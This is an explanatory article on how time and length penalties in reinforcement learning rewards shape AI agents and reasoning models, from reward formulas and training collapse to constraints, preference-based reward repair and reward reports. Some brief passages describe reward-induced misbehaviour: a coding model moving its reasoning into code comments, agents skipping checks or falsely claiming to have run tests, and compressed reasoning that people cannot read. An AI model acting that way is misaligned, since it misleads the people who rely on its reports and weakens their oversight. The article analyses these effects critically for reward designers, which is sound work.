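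reward = c + 0.3 × c × (1 − ℓ/L) − β × (1 − c) × (1 − ℓ/L)

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, ℓ is the length and L is the limit of 8,192 tokens. (They also add a fixed bonus for correct formatting.) For a wrong answer, the last term subtracts almost all of β if the answer is short and nothing if it reaches the limit. That rewards long wrong answers. The derivation instead gives wrong answers a reward of −β × ℓ, which penalises the long ones.

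The explanation stands if the formula is a misprint and the program followed the derivation. If the program followed the formula instead, pressure on wrong answers pushed the other way and can't have caused the collapse. The results fit the printed formula slightly better. Among the three runs with a β above zero, answers at steps 200, 400 and 600 were longest with 0.10 and shortest with 0.01. A larger penalty on long answers should have shortened them faster. But there was only one run at each setting, so the order may be luck.

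The table also has too few runs to show much about β. Four of the five runs collapsed, and the survivor was one of the two with a β of zero. If β made no difference and one run survived by chance, it would still be one of those two 40% of the time.

Lee and colleagues also compare a wider set of rewards, in which all eight results with what they class as a continuous length penalty on wrong answers collapsed, compared with one of the six without. This is stronger evidence, but the classification is doubtful in places. One of the collapsed methods, GRPO-LEAD (a different method from *LEAD*), gives every wrong answer a flat −1 in the formula they print, with no length penalty. Another, ReCut, subtracts 1 divided by the length, which again penalises short wrong answers most. The clearest example of the fault they describe is a penalty of 0.3 × ℓ/L on every answer, which ended at 68.0% with 561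 tokens.

These methods all give a strong, fixed reward for making correct answers shorter. That reward could be the main cause of collapse, and the treatment of wrong answers could make collapse more or less likely. Separating the two effects would take many more runs, and each run used about 48 hours of processor time. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few starting points and only one model size.

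The surviving model also lost more accuracy on harder problems than on MATH-500. Its accuracy on OlympiadBench fell from 55.3% to 33.2%, and its score on the 30 problems of the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) fell from nine correct to three. A developer who tracked only MATH-500 would have seen a 59% saving with a loss of 4 points.

In the study's collapsed runs, the share of groups whose answers all earned the same reward passed 50% about 200 steps before accuracy fell. That share stayed below 35% in stable runs.

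### An adaptive penalty

Lee and colleagues' remedy, ACOER, charges no wrong answers for length and adjusts the pressure on correct ones. A correct answer earns

1 + α × log(1 + 5 × (1 − ℓ/B)) / log 6

where B is a length budget and α (alpha) is the weight on brevity. B is 85% of the recent average length of correct answers, with a minimum of 512 tokens, so it shrinks as the model gets more concise. The weight α starts at 0.02. It grows by 2% at each adjustment while accuracy holds up and shrinks by 5% if accuracy has dropped by 2 percentage points over the last 100 steps. (As printed, the logarithm has no value for an answer more than 2% longer than the recent average, so the program presumably cuts it off somewhere.)

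After 1,200 steps the model scored 88.4% on MATH-500 with 2,134 tokens, a reduction of 62%. It matched the untrained model on OlympiadBench and solved 11 of the 30 AIME problems, up from nine. On MATH-500, the reduction in tokens was largest on the easiest of the five levels, at 79%, where it did the least harm. It was 53% on the hardest level, where accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6%.

Lee and colleagues report one successful training run of ACOER, which doesn't establish that it is stable, because the fixed reward with a β of zero also looked fairly safe in one of its two runs. The adjustment, which lowers α to reduce the pressure, also works only in mixed groups, because α cancels out in an all-correct group, just as λ did.

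In a comparison run that rewarded only accuracy, accuracy stayed at 88.8% and token use still fell by 26%. Training without a length penalty therefore accounts for part of the saving.

### Easy, hard and partly solvable questions

Even a stable penalty can be wrong for some problems. A penalty that does no harm on a primary-school sum may cut off the working on an olympiad problem, while one mild enough for the olympiad problem leaves pages of padding on the sum. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, call this the difficulty–penalty mismatch.

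They also describe a "diluted baseline". Under the correct-only form, GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group average, which includes zeros for wrong answers. If a quarter of the answers are correct and those average 4,000 tokens, the formula in effect compares a correct answer's length with 1,000 tokens, so even a correct answer of average length is treated as far too long.

Before division by the standard deviation, a correct answer of average length has an advantage of (1 − pass rate) × (1 − λ × length). With a λ of 0.00007 and a pass rate of 25%, the advantage is 0.54, compared with 0.75 without a length penalty. The model still learns to prefer the correct answer, but less strongly. The comparison between two correct answers doesn't change, since both have the same baseline.

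Peng and colleagues' results don't fit the mismatch explanation neatly either. They added a plain length penalty to two 1.5-billion-parameter models. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school problems, accuracy fell from 81.2% to 76.1% for the first model and from 86.9% to 77.2% for the second. On the 2025 AIME, the first model's accuracy rose from 21.9% to 23.3%, while the second's fell from 31.1% to 27.5%. Accuracy fell most on the easier test, GSM8K, where the models cut their answers from about 1,700 tokens to 421 and 224. Their AIME answers stayed above 6,000 tokens.

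Normalising may explain this. Easy questions produce the most groups in which every answer is correct, and in those groups only length affects the normalised reward, so the designer's weight has no effect. But Peng and colleagues trained only on competition problems, so the behaviour would have had to carry over from the easier competition problems to GSM8K.

DDCA compares lengths only among correct answers and multiplies the length term by the pass rate, so a question the model gets right a quarter of the time has its length term cut to a quarter. One model trained with DDCA scored 85.0% on GSM8K and 26.5% on the AIME, and used about a quarter fewer tokens overall. The same training with no length penalty reached 85.1% and 25.0%, so DDCA's main gain over it is in token use.

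Scaling the length penalty by difficulty assumes that harder questions need longer answers. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *To Think or Not to Think* by sampling 64 answers to each question from three sizes of Qwen3. Length mattered mainly on questions that a model got right 25% to 75% of the time. On these questions, accuracy peaked near the average length of the correct answers and was lower for shorter and longer answers. Length made little difference on questions that a model nearly always got right, or got right less than 25% of the time.

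This correlation doesn't show that stopping a long answer earlier would have made it correct, because a model writes more as a result of its reasoning going wrong. He and colleagues also left out questions with fewer than three correct answers in 64 attempts, so the result doesn't show whether much longer attempts would solve problems that a model almost never solves.

He and colleagues then trained models with a simple reward for short answers and another for long ones, and both had unintended effects. Under the short-answer reward, a 4-billion-parameter model's answers first became shorter, then grew longer again, mostly when they were wrong. They suspect that the constant pressure to be brief had damaged the model's ability to finish a solution, making more of its answers incoherent. Under the long-answer reward, answers grew longer as intended, but the later increases came with more repetition.

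The CARE method sorts the 16 answers to each question by length and compares the accuracy of the shorter half with that of the longer half. The reward penalises length if the shorter half was more accurate, increases with length if the longer half was, and does not depend on length if they tie. The halves always tie when the answers are all correct or all wrong, so CARE applies no length term in those groups, where normalising would erase the term's weight.

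Training with the length reward raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy over four tests from 52.7% to 57.4% and cut its average answer length from 11,078 tokens to 6,907. Training on correctness alone reached 54.8% with 7,767 tokens, so about four fifths of the reduction in length needed no length reward. This is probably because the training program cut off answers at 6,144 tokens, which works as a deadline.

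In the same comparison, DAST, an earlier method that adapts its penalty to each question's difficulty, lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's score to 44.1% and made its answers longer. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it raised the score and shortened the answers. A difficulty rule that suits one model may therefore not suit another in the same family.

### Tasks that need little reasoning

Gurung and colleagues trained a model to read a short story and answer yes or no to whether it contained a plot hole. They used a crude length penalty, subtracting up to half a point from every answer, right or wrong. Accuracy rose from 88.7% to 91.9%, and the average answer fell from 115 tokens to 17.

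The test set was 15% of 414 stories, or about 62, so the improvement amounts to only two stories. Still, the penalty shortened the model's output without a collapse in accuracy, probably because the trained model could judge the story without writing out much reasoning. In a variant that also used Gurung and colleagues' own method for compressing reasoning, answers shrank to six tokens and accuracy reached 93.5%.

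Models trained on subjective tasks may drop their reasoning even with no length penalty. *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026) describes training on tasks where the model assigns a label that is partly a matter of opinion. After about 70 steps the reasoning shrank towards nothing, because guessing the label straight away earned at least as much reward.

*Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports both extremes of answer length in training on questions about sound. With plain GRPO, answers shrank to almost nothing. When the researchers added rewards for good intermediate steps but no length penalty, answers grew without limit. With both the step rewards and a length penalty, length held steady. Here the penalty offsets the step rewards, which favour longer answers, so removing it would be a mistake.

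A developer who sees answers get shorter therefore can't assume that the length penalty caused it. A second run with the penalty set to zero would show whether it did, and most of the comparisons above would mean little without such a run.

### Charging each step of the reasoning

With a penalty on total length, the model must learn which parts of its reasoning it can drop. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead targets the penalty at specific parts of the reasoning. The program splits the reasoning into chunks and, after each one, measures the probability the model assigns to the right answer. A chunk counts as progress if it raises this probability.

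A correct answer that is longer than the median correct answer in its group receives a penalty proportional to the excess length. The program then divides that penalty among the chunks in proportion to e^(−gain/τ), where the gain is the rise in the logarithm of the probability and τ (tau) sets how sharply the shares differ. For example, if τ is 1 and an answer has four chunks with gains of 0, 2, 0 and 0, the second chunk receives about 4% of the penalty and the others receive about 32% each.

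A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way raised its average score on five tests from 47.7% to 53.4%, while its answers shrank from 9,775 tokens to 3,486. A 7-billion-parameter model went from 64.2% to 66.8% with about half the tokens. Li and colleagues compare these results with the untrained models and with other methods for shortening answers. Since training on correctness alone also raises accuracy and shortens answers, some of the improvement probably does not come from the stepwise penalty.

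The method can discourage a model from checking its answers. If the last chunk in the example only confirms an answer the model had already reached, its gain is zero and it takes one of the large shares of the penalty. Li and colleagues count "redundant verification" among the things they want to remove. A check that finds a mistake avoids a large share because it raises the probability of the right answer. But the model can't predict which kind of check it is about to make, so whether it keeps checking depends on how often its checks find mistakes during training, and it will learn to stop on problems where it seldom errs.

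These accuracy figures would not reveal that a model had stopped checking its work. A model that skips checks on problems it already gets right scores the same and looks more efficient until it is given unfamiliar problems.

### Tool calls and turns in a coding agent

The studies so far use mathematics, where an answer is a single piece of text. A coding agent reads files, runs commands and waits for results, so more things contribute to the time it takes. Commercial developers also penalize length. He and colleagues note that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, used a length penalty in training its Kimi k1.5 model. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, describes more fully what such a penalty can include.

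For its Composer 2 model, Cursor adds up thinking tokens, the tokens in tool calls and their output, the tokens in the final message, the number of tool calls and the number of turns, each with its own weight. If x is the total, the penalty is

((1 + k × x)^(1 − q) − 1) / (k × (1 − q))

where k and q set the shape of the curve. Cursor chose a curve that rises steeply at first and then flattens, because a bit of extra effort is more noticeable on a quick request than on a job with hundreds of tool calls.

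With k at 1 and q at 0.5 (values chosen for illustration), the penalty is 2 × (√(1 + x) − 1). Going from 0 to 3 units adds 2 points to the penalty, and so does going from 99 to 120. The penalty therefore gives the agent a strong incentive to answer a simple question at once, but only a weak one to cut corners late in a long job. A final test that takes 9 units adds 2 points if it comes after 15 units of work, but only 0.8 after 120.

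As with lateness penalties, the flattening encourages gambling. In the earlier choice between a rewrite that takes 100 minutes and a patch that takes 10 or 190, with each minute counted as one unit, the rewrite would lose 18.1 points and the patch would lose 15.1 on average. A developer who wants to avoid occasional very long runs would want a penalty that rises more steeply as a run gets longer.

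Cursor found that the model learned efficient habits under such penalties, including making several tool calls at once. This probably reflects the penalty on turns, since a penalty on tokens alone would not favour parallel calls. Cursor does not compare results with and without the penalties, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

Composer 2.5, the next version, also earned rewards for brevity, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. When the model made a wrong tool call in training, Cursor's team inserted text that suggested better calls. This text identifies the call to change, which a penalty per call can't do.

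### What an accuracy score can miss

Cursor monitored Composer 2 for unwanted behaviour during training. The model began to write long stretches of reasoning in code comments, and at times it stopped using any tool except the terminal. Cursor added rewards in response, and it also penalised the model for writing a to-do list and leaving items unfinished.

Cursor's observations come from a real product, but it gives no rates and doesn't say what caused them. The comments, at least, are what one would expect if thinking tokens were penalised more heavily than the tokens in an edit. The model would then move its reasoning into the edit, where the penalty was lower, and the user would have to delete it.

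Length penalties should lead agents to skip checks, although none of these studies counted skipped checks. At 0.00007 points per token on every answer, a check of 1,500 tokens lowers the reward by 0.105, so it is worth making only if it raises the chance of success by more than 10.5 percentage points, which few final checks do. An agent could also claim to have finished without having run the tests. If the reward depends on hidden tests, a false claim gains nothing, but if the grader relies partly on the agent's own account, the agent can save tokens this way without losing reward. It is reasonable to suspect that length penalties encourage such claims, but this effect has not yet been measured.

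A token penalty is also likely to make the agent ask the user the wrong number of questions. At the same rate, the agent loses 0.002 points for a 30-token question and 0.35 for reading 5,000 tokens of code to find the answer, so it will ask whenever it can. In the billing-page example, the developer lost 13 points of a 50-point repair to the idle time and interruption caused by one question. That is 0.26 on this scale, more than a hundred times the token penalty for asking.

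Adding a separate penalty of 0.26 per question would correct that. A penalty of 0.50 would stop the agent from asking even when the alternative is 5,000 tokens of searching, and the agent might guess instead. The agent also stops asking, whatever the penalty, if nobody answers during training, because each question then uses up a turn and yields no information. CLARITI, described at the start, avoided some of this because its training took account of whether the user could answer. Cursor separately tests how its model handles vague requests and whether it avoids editing code when a user has only asked a question.

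Shorter reasoning may also be harder to follow. Lee and colleagues warn that concise answers can hide brittle reasoning and that people could misuse such methods to make a model less transparent, but they didn't test how well anyone could follow the shortened text. Gurung and colleagues' compression method lets the model carry out part of its reasoning as lists of numbers that never become words. A length penalty that counts only written tokens favours this method, even though a person who wants to know why the model found a plot hole would have almost nothing to read.

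## Correcting the weights: limits, feedback and choice by the user

Many people can say how long a wait they would accept, though few know how many points a minute of waiting should subtract. A designer can therefore replace the weight with a limit. The agent must then maximise the value it delivers, V, while keeping average waiting, W, at or below w minutes.

### How a limit sets the charge

Training programs often handle a limit by turning it back into a charge that adjusts itself. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describes the usual approach, which combines value and waiting in one score:

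score = V − λ × (W − w)

Here λ (lambda), called a multiplier, is the charge per minute of waiting. The agent can't affect λ × w, so it faces the ordinary reward with a time weight of λ. The agent tries to raise the score, while the program moves λ in whichever direction lowers it. When waiting exceeds the limit, a higher λ lowers the score, and when waiting is under the limit, a lower λ does. The slope of the score with respect to λ is −(W − w), which gives the update

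new λ = max(0, λ + step size × (W − w))

The charge stops at zero because a negative one would reward the agent for making people wait.

In the four-option example, the thorough repair is worth 9 points and takes 5 minutes, asking first is worth 7.5 points and takes 2, and the quick try is worth 6 points and takes 1. Suppose the limit is an average of 3 minutes, the step size is 0.2 and the charge starts at zero.

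| Update | Charge | What the agent does | Average wait | New charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Thorough repair | 5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | Thorough repair | 5 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.8 | Ask first | 2 | 0.6 |

The next update lowers the charge to 0.4, and the agent goes back to thorough repairs. The charge then keeps cycling through 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. In each cycle the agent asks twice and does one thorough repair, so the wait averages 3 minutes and the value averages 8 points. A fixed charge can't reliably produce this result, because the average wait drops from 5 minutes to 2 when the charge rises above 0.5.

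The cycling causes trouble when training stops, because the designer may be left with an agent that always takes 5 minutes. Roy notes that the best policy under a limit may have to be random, and here it would ask in two thirds of jobs. Real agents also take time to change their behaviour, which makes the swings larger. If the assistant needs ten more updates to respond after the charge passes 0.5, the charge will have reached 4.8, where the quick try is best. The assistant then learns to rush, although the limit never required it.

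A limit on the average wait can also allow long waits. If asking is worth only 6.5 points, as in the case where no linear charge makes the agent ask, a 3-minute limit on the average leads the agent to split its jobs between quick tries and thorough repairs, and half the developers wait 5 minutes. The designer could instead allow no more than 1% of jobs to take longer than 3 minutes. The agent would then ask in the other 99%, because asking is the best option that takes 3 minutes or less.

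### A search through 343 combinations

Roy compared fixed weights with limits in a simple video game, where an agent had to reach a goal while obeying three rules: look at a marker 90% of the time, stay off forbidden terrain 99% of the time, and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. With fixed weights, the agent lost points at every step where it broke a rule. Roy tried seven weights for each rule, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained an agent on every combination.

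With the marker rule alone, all seven agents obeyed it, and those with weights below 2 also reached the goal efficiently. Adding the terrain rule made 49 combinations of weights, of which only two produced an agent that obeyed both rules and navigated well. With all three rules, none of the 343 combinations worked.

The terrain rule is harder to obey than the marker rule because avoiding the forbidden ground makes the goal harder to reach, so the drop isn't due only to the number of rules. The grid is also coarse, with seven values per weight, so the search doesn't prove that no set of three weights would work. But a designer who finds nothing after 343 training runs is unlikely to do better by hand.

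Roy's agent obeyed each limit when it was imposed alone. When Roy imposed five at once, the agent obeyed them all but gave up on reaching the goal, because any attempt to navigate risked breaking one. Roy solved this by making success another limit, which required the agent to reach the goal in 99% of runs. Agents then reached the goal while obeying the other limits, and they learned faster when the multiplier for success also raised the weight on the main reward.

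These agents trained for 10 million steps, while each agent in the search over two rules trained for 3 million, so the comparison isn't quite even. But that search used 147 million steps in total, and the designer still had to pick out the two agents that worked. In a larger and more realistic game world, the method met four limits and completed the task after up to 50 million steps.

### Limits that no policy can meet

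If the assistant isn't allowed to give up, its fastest option takes a minute, so under a 30-second limit the delay penalty would rise by at least 0.1 at every update, forever. Roy tested an extreme case by forbidding the game character to touch the ground during 7.5 million steps of training, then replacing that rule with one it could obey. The multiplier kept growing, and the agent's performance collapsed.

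Roy's remedy rescales the multipliers and the weight on the main reward so that they add up to 1. This kept training stable in the same test. The rescaling limits the size of the multipliers but not their ratio to the weight on the main reward, because that weight can shrink towards zero. An agent facing a rule it cannot satisfy will therefore still neglect its task.

If the assistant is allowed to give up, it can meet the 30-second limit by abandoning half its jobs and rushing the rest. A limit on waiting therefore needs to be paired with a minimum level of success, much like the one Roy added.

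The final charge is a useful check on whether a limit is reasonable. With a 3-minute limit, the charge settles around 0.5 points per minute, or $30 per hour of a developer's time at the earlier price of $1 per point. A 90-second limit implies $90 an hour, and a 30-second limit implies $360. A designer who finds $360 an hour absurd should relax the limit.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that constraints only move the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying constraints. That is true, but users can debate a 3-minute limit more easily than a charge of 0.5. Limits suit cases where the number comes from a contract, a regulation or experience. Their main drawback is that the agent isn't penalised for waiting below the limit. With a limit of 6 minutes, the assistant would take an extra minute to gain a hundredth of a point. Keeping a small time charge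 alongside the limit prevents this. Separate limits for each group, such as drivers and pedestrians, stop the agent from meeting an overall average by making one group wait too long.

### The written weight as a clue

When nobody can name a sensible limit either, the designer can try to infer the weights from what people write, prefer or do. Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, starts from the reward the designer has already written. According to Roy, it treats that reward as a single observation of what the designer intended and looks for a probabilistic model that explains it.

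Suppose a designer set a delay penalty of 1 point per minute, tested the assistant on the four-option job and was happy to see it ask first. Any penalty between 0.5 and 1.5 would have produced the same behaviour, so the test couldn't distinguish between them. The assistant later meets a job where a careful repair is worth 15 points and takes 8 minutes, and a quick one is worth 7 points and takes 1 minute. At 1 point per minute, the careful repair wins by 7 to 6. At 0.5 it wins by 11 to 6.5, but at 1.5 the quick repair wins by 5.5 to 3.

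Knowing the range makes no difference to an agent that maximises its average return, because the middle of the range is still 1. The knowledge does help an agent that can ask the designer, or a cautious agent that picks the option with the better worst case, which here is the quick repair.

This approach is most useful when an agent moves from the jobs its designer tested to unfamiliar ones. However, it can make the agent too cautious, because a wide range of possible delay penalties can rule out good options. It also relies on an assumption about how the designer chose the penalty, and one copied from another project is weak evidence of what she wants.

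### Repairing a reward from preferences

People's choices between finished runs can correct a weight more directly. In the billing-page example, the assistant could trace the fault alone for a return of 20, or ask a question for a return of 25 (30 points minus 5 for the interruption). If the developer prefers the run without the question, the penalty for an interruption should be more than 10. Each such choice narrows the range of possible weights.

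Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call their version Preference-Based Reward Repair. A person writes a reward, the program trains an agent on it, people compare runs, and the program uses their preferences to update the reward before training again. The idea is that people can often write a reward that reflects what they want but can't foresee every way an agent might exploit it. In the environments that Pan and colleagues built, this method did substantially better than learning a reward from preferences alone, and better than other repair methods. The written reward probably ranks most runs correctly already, so people's comparisons can be used to fix its mistakes.

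Repair is a good choice when the reward is roughly right and people can recognise a bad run. But people can judge only what they see, so if the record of a run leaves out the colleagues queuing for the test machine, the repaired reward will leave them out too. Raters' impressions can also be misleading. The people who rated slower chatbot replies as more thoughtful would have repaired the reward in favour of delay. Showing raters how long each affected person waited would address the missing information, though not necessarily the misleading impressions.

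### One disagreement with a plan

Users also reveal something about their weights when they reject an agent's plan. *Explanation through Reward Model Reconciliation using POMDP Tree Search* (Kraske, Saksena and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a company that sends two repair workers to three buildings with faulty heating or cooling. A fault that lasts three time steps brings a penalty of 250 at the first building and 125 at each of the others. Sending out a worker brings a penalty of 4 or 5.

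At one point all three buildings have faults, and the planning program sends both workers to the first. A user would rather send one of them to the second. The method finds the smallest change in the weights, measured as the sum of the absolute changes, that makes the user's plan at least as good as the program's. It lowers the weight on the first building's penalty from 1 to 0.68 and leaves the others almost unchanged. The program can then tell the user that she seems to give that penalty about 70% of the weight used in the program's plan.

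Kraske and colleagues designed the method to explain plans to users, but they note that it could also update the weights. Updating them after a single disagreement would be risky. The method stops at the first set of weights that fits, so a user who valued the penalty at 30% could get the same estimate of 68%. The method also assumes that any disagreement comes from the weights. The user may instead agree with the weights but think that one worker is enough to fix the first building, or she may have found a better plan, since the planner in the example was only approximate.

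An estimate like this is a good starting point for a conversation. It suits users who review plans before they take effect, because they can say why they disagree. An agent that changed its weights automatically might adapt to a user's misunderstanding.

### What behaviour can't reveal about impatience

A deeper problem with inferring time costs from behaviour is that different kinds of delay penalty can explain the same choice. Suppose a developer is equally happy with a 50-point patch now and a 100-point repair in 69 minutes. She might discount by 1% per minute, or she might lose about 0.72 points for each minute she waits. A 100-point repair that takes 200 minutes would be worth about 13 points to her if she discounts, but about −45 if she loses a fixed amount per minute. If she discounts and the agent assumes a fixed penalty, it will refuse a job she wants done.

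The designer could separate these two explanations by asking her about a longer delay, for example whether she would prefer the 200-minute repair to a 10-point patch now. But Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show a limit of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour. When the range of possible rewards is unrestricted, a method that assumes a discount factor at all different from the person's own can't guarantee a reward close to the true one. On their scale from 0 to 1, the error can reach at least 0.5, which means the two rewards are almost unrelated.

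Their proof relies on the safe form of shaping, which adds points for changes in the score of the agent's situation. With the right discount factor, the extra points cancel out and behaviour stays the same, so no one can tell from behaviour whether they are there. If the assumed factor is off by 0.001, each step leaves an error of 0.001 times the next situation's score. With scores of a million, that is 1,000 points per step, enough to outweigh the rest of the reward.

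This result is a worst case. Skalse and Abate point out that restricting the possible rewards may avoid it, provided the true reward is among those that remain. A designer who estimates three or four named weights has already ruled out most of the strange rewards in the proof. The result is a stronger warning to anyone who lets a neural network learn an arbitrary reward from behaviour.

People may not discount by a constant factor. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, cite extensive evidence that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. Hyperbolic discounting divides a reward t steps away by 1 + k × t, where k measures impatience. In their example, k is 1 and the rewards are −1 for buying a gym membership, −16 for exercising at the next step, and 30 for the benefits of exercise one step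 later. Before joining, a person values the whole plan at −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so she buys the membership. Once she has it, she values exercising at −16 + 15 = −1, so she goes home without exercising.

Someone who foresaw this would never join, and someone who stuck to the original plan would exercise. A program that watches her go home has to guess both which kind of planner she is and how much she dislikes exercise. Skalse and Abate prove that even unlimited observations can leave the reward too ambiguous to find the best policy under a different form of discounting. A designer who infers a reward from impatient people and then trains an agent with an ordinary discount factor faces this problem.

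Inferring the weights from behaviour is therefore safest when the agent will face delays similar to those in the data. For longer delays, the designer needs to ask people directly, and to decide whether the agent should follow the preferences a person has when buying the membership or those they have later, when they choose to go home.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Designers can also accept that the reward is faulty and limit how far the agent can go in pursuing it. They start with a trusted policy, such as the one already in use, and penalise the agent for behaving differently. Laidlaw and colleagues justify this by noting that a proxy reward usually tracks the true objective under familiar behaviour. Problems start when training takes the agent into situations where the proxy no longer tracks that objective.

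Their measure of difference compares how often each policy meets each combination of situation and action:

distance = average of (new frequency / trusted frequency) − 1

The agent loses points in proportion to the square root of the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the new policy departs from the trusted one, averaged over the new policy's behaviour. Suppose cars under the trusted policy spend 0.1% of their time stopped on a slip road, and a new policy raises that to 50%. The square root of the divergence is then about 16. If the new policy instead raised some other behaviour from 10% to 20%, it would be about 0.33. The penalty therefore falls mostly on behaviour that the trusted policy almost never showed.

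A common alternative, used in training chatbots, compares only the probabilities of actions in each situation. Laidlaw and colleagues show why this can fail over a long run. In their insulin task, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each decision looks close to the trusted one, but the small differences add up until the patient's blood sugar is far outside the healthy range.

The theory also suggests making the penalty proportional to √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the trusted policy. This factor is 0.44 when r is 0.9 and 0.87 when r is 0.5, so a worse proxy needs a stronger penalty. The designer has to estimate r, since nobody has written down the true reward.

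Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method on the speed reward that left cars parked on the slip road and on the COVID reward with no term for political cost. The table gives median true scores over five training runs, with traffic scores in thousands. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Policy | Traffic | COVID |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −2.28 | −12.26 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 |
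| Proxy, chatbot-style penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 |
| Proxy, chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 |

In traffic, the chi-squared penalty turned a disastrous result into a clear improvement on the trusted policy, with 84% of the gain that training on the true reward would have brought. For COVID it achieved only 11% of that gain, and another variant of the penalty reached only 21%. The best COVID policy probably differs greatly from the trusted one, and the penalty discourages good departures as well as bad ones.

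The results are also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers reported each method at the penalty strength that gave the best true score. A designer can't see that score and so can't use it to choose the strength, although the chi-squared penalty tended to work over a wider range of strengths. Both faults in the table involve wrong or missing measures rather than wrong weights, so the evidence on misweighting is indirect. The theory requires only that the proxy and the true reward are correlated, and a reward with slightly wrong weights should usually meet that condition.

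The method suits a system that already works acceptably and could do serious harm if it changed unexpectedly. It is a poor choice when the current behaviour is the problem. If the trusted assistant never asks questions, the distance becomes infinite as soon as the new assistant asks any, so the new assistant can't learn to ask, however useful the answers would be. A traffic signal trained to stay close to one that neglects pedestrians will tend to neglect them too.

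### Letting users set the weights

If users differ in how much they mind waiting, any single delay penalty will be wrong for some of them. A designer can instead train one agent to work with many penalties. Roy describes a method of this kind for designing drug molecules, where chemists have to balance several properties. During training, the program draws random weights that add up to 1, gives them to the model as an extra input, and uses them to score the model's molecules. After training, a chemist can enter new weights without retraining the model.

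The training program would draw a new delay penalty for each practice job and show it to the coding assistant. A developer could then choose "careful" (a penalty of 0.3), "balanced" (1) or "fast" (3), and the assistant would do the thorough repair, ask first or make the quick try, respectively. The designer has to choose penalties that produce different behaviour, which even spacing doesn't guarantee. For example, the assistant would ask first at 0.6, 1 and 1.4.

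Some compromises may still be impossible to reach, because the agent maximises a weighted sum at every setting. Roy's method therefore lets chemists specify a target region of results instead of weights. Similarly, a developer could ask for a repair that takes about 3 minutes.

Many commercial reasoning models now have an effort setting that trades speed and cost against thoroughness, and many cars have comfort and sport modes. Users choose between behaviours without seeing how the software produces them. An effort setting might change a weight learned in training, or it might cap the length of the reasoning. A cap would act as a deadline and could stop the model partway through a hard problem.

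User-set weights work best when the person choosing also bears the consequences. A driver who selects a faster mode may save herself a minute by making pedestrians wait, so she should be able to change the weight on her own time but not on theirs. Similarly, the developer could set the penalty for her own interruptions while the team sets the penalty for colleagues' idle time. Users also need to know what each setting does, and "About 1 minute, works 60% of the time" is more informative than "fast". The designer still has to choose the default carefully, because many users will never change it.

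### Recording changes after deployment

A weight that was right at launch can become wrong as people respond to the agent. If the agent works well, developers will send it more faults. With less time between jobs, each minute of its time is worth more, so the original delay penalty could become too low even if nothing else changes.

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) proposes a document that designers keep updating while a system is in use. Its six sections cover the system's basic details, goals, affected people and organisations, implementation, evaluation and maintenance. Its questions include whether the designers scaled several terms to combine them, how they chose the scaling, and which measures they monitor but leave out of the reward, such as differences in performance between groups.

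The maintenance section sets a schedule for reviews and lists events that should trigger an extra one. A trigger might be a measurement that crosses a safety threshold, or a demand from a group with the right to call for an audit. A changelog then records each update and the reason for it. An entry for the coding assistant might read:

- Change: interruption penalty raised from 5 to 12 points.
- Reason: 40% of developers had switched questions off.
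- Expected effect: fewer questions and longer repairs.
- Check after two weeks: broken repairs, and idle minutes among colleagues.

The earlier values of the weights are the most important thing to record, because raising one weight also changes how it trades off against every other. Without that record, a later designer who sees slow repairs may raise the delay penalty and bring back the rushing that an earlier change had fixed.

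Gilbert and colleagues illustrate the format with a chatbot, a game-playing program, a film recommender and a traffic controller, but they don't test whether teams that keep such reports choose better weights. A report can't correct a weight by itself, and a team under pressure may fill it in as a formality. Reports are most worthwhile for systems that change often or affect people who have no say in the settings, such as pedestrians at a crossing. A report helps those people only if it is public and names someone who must respond to their complaints.
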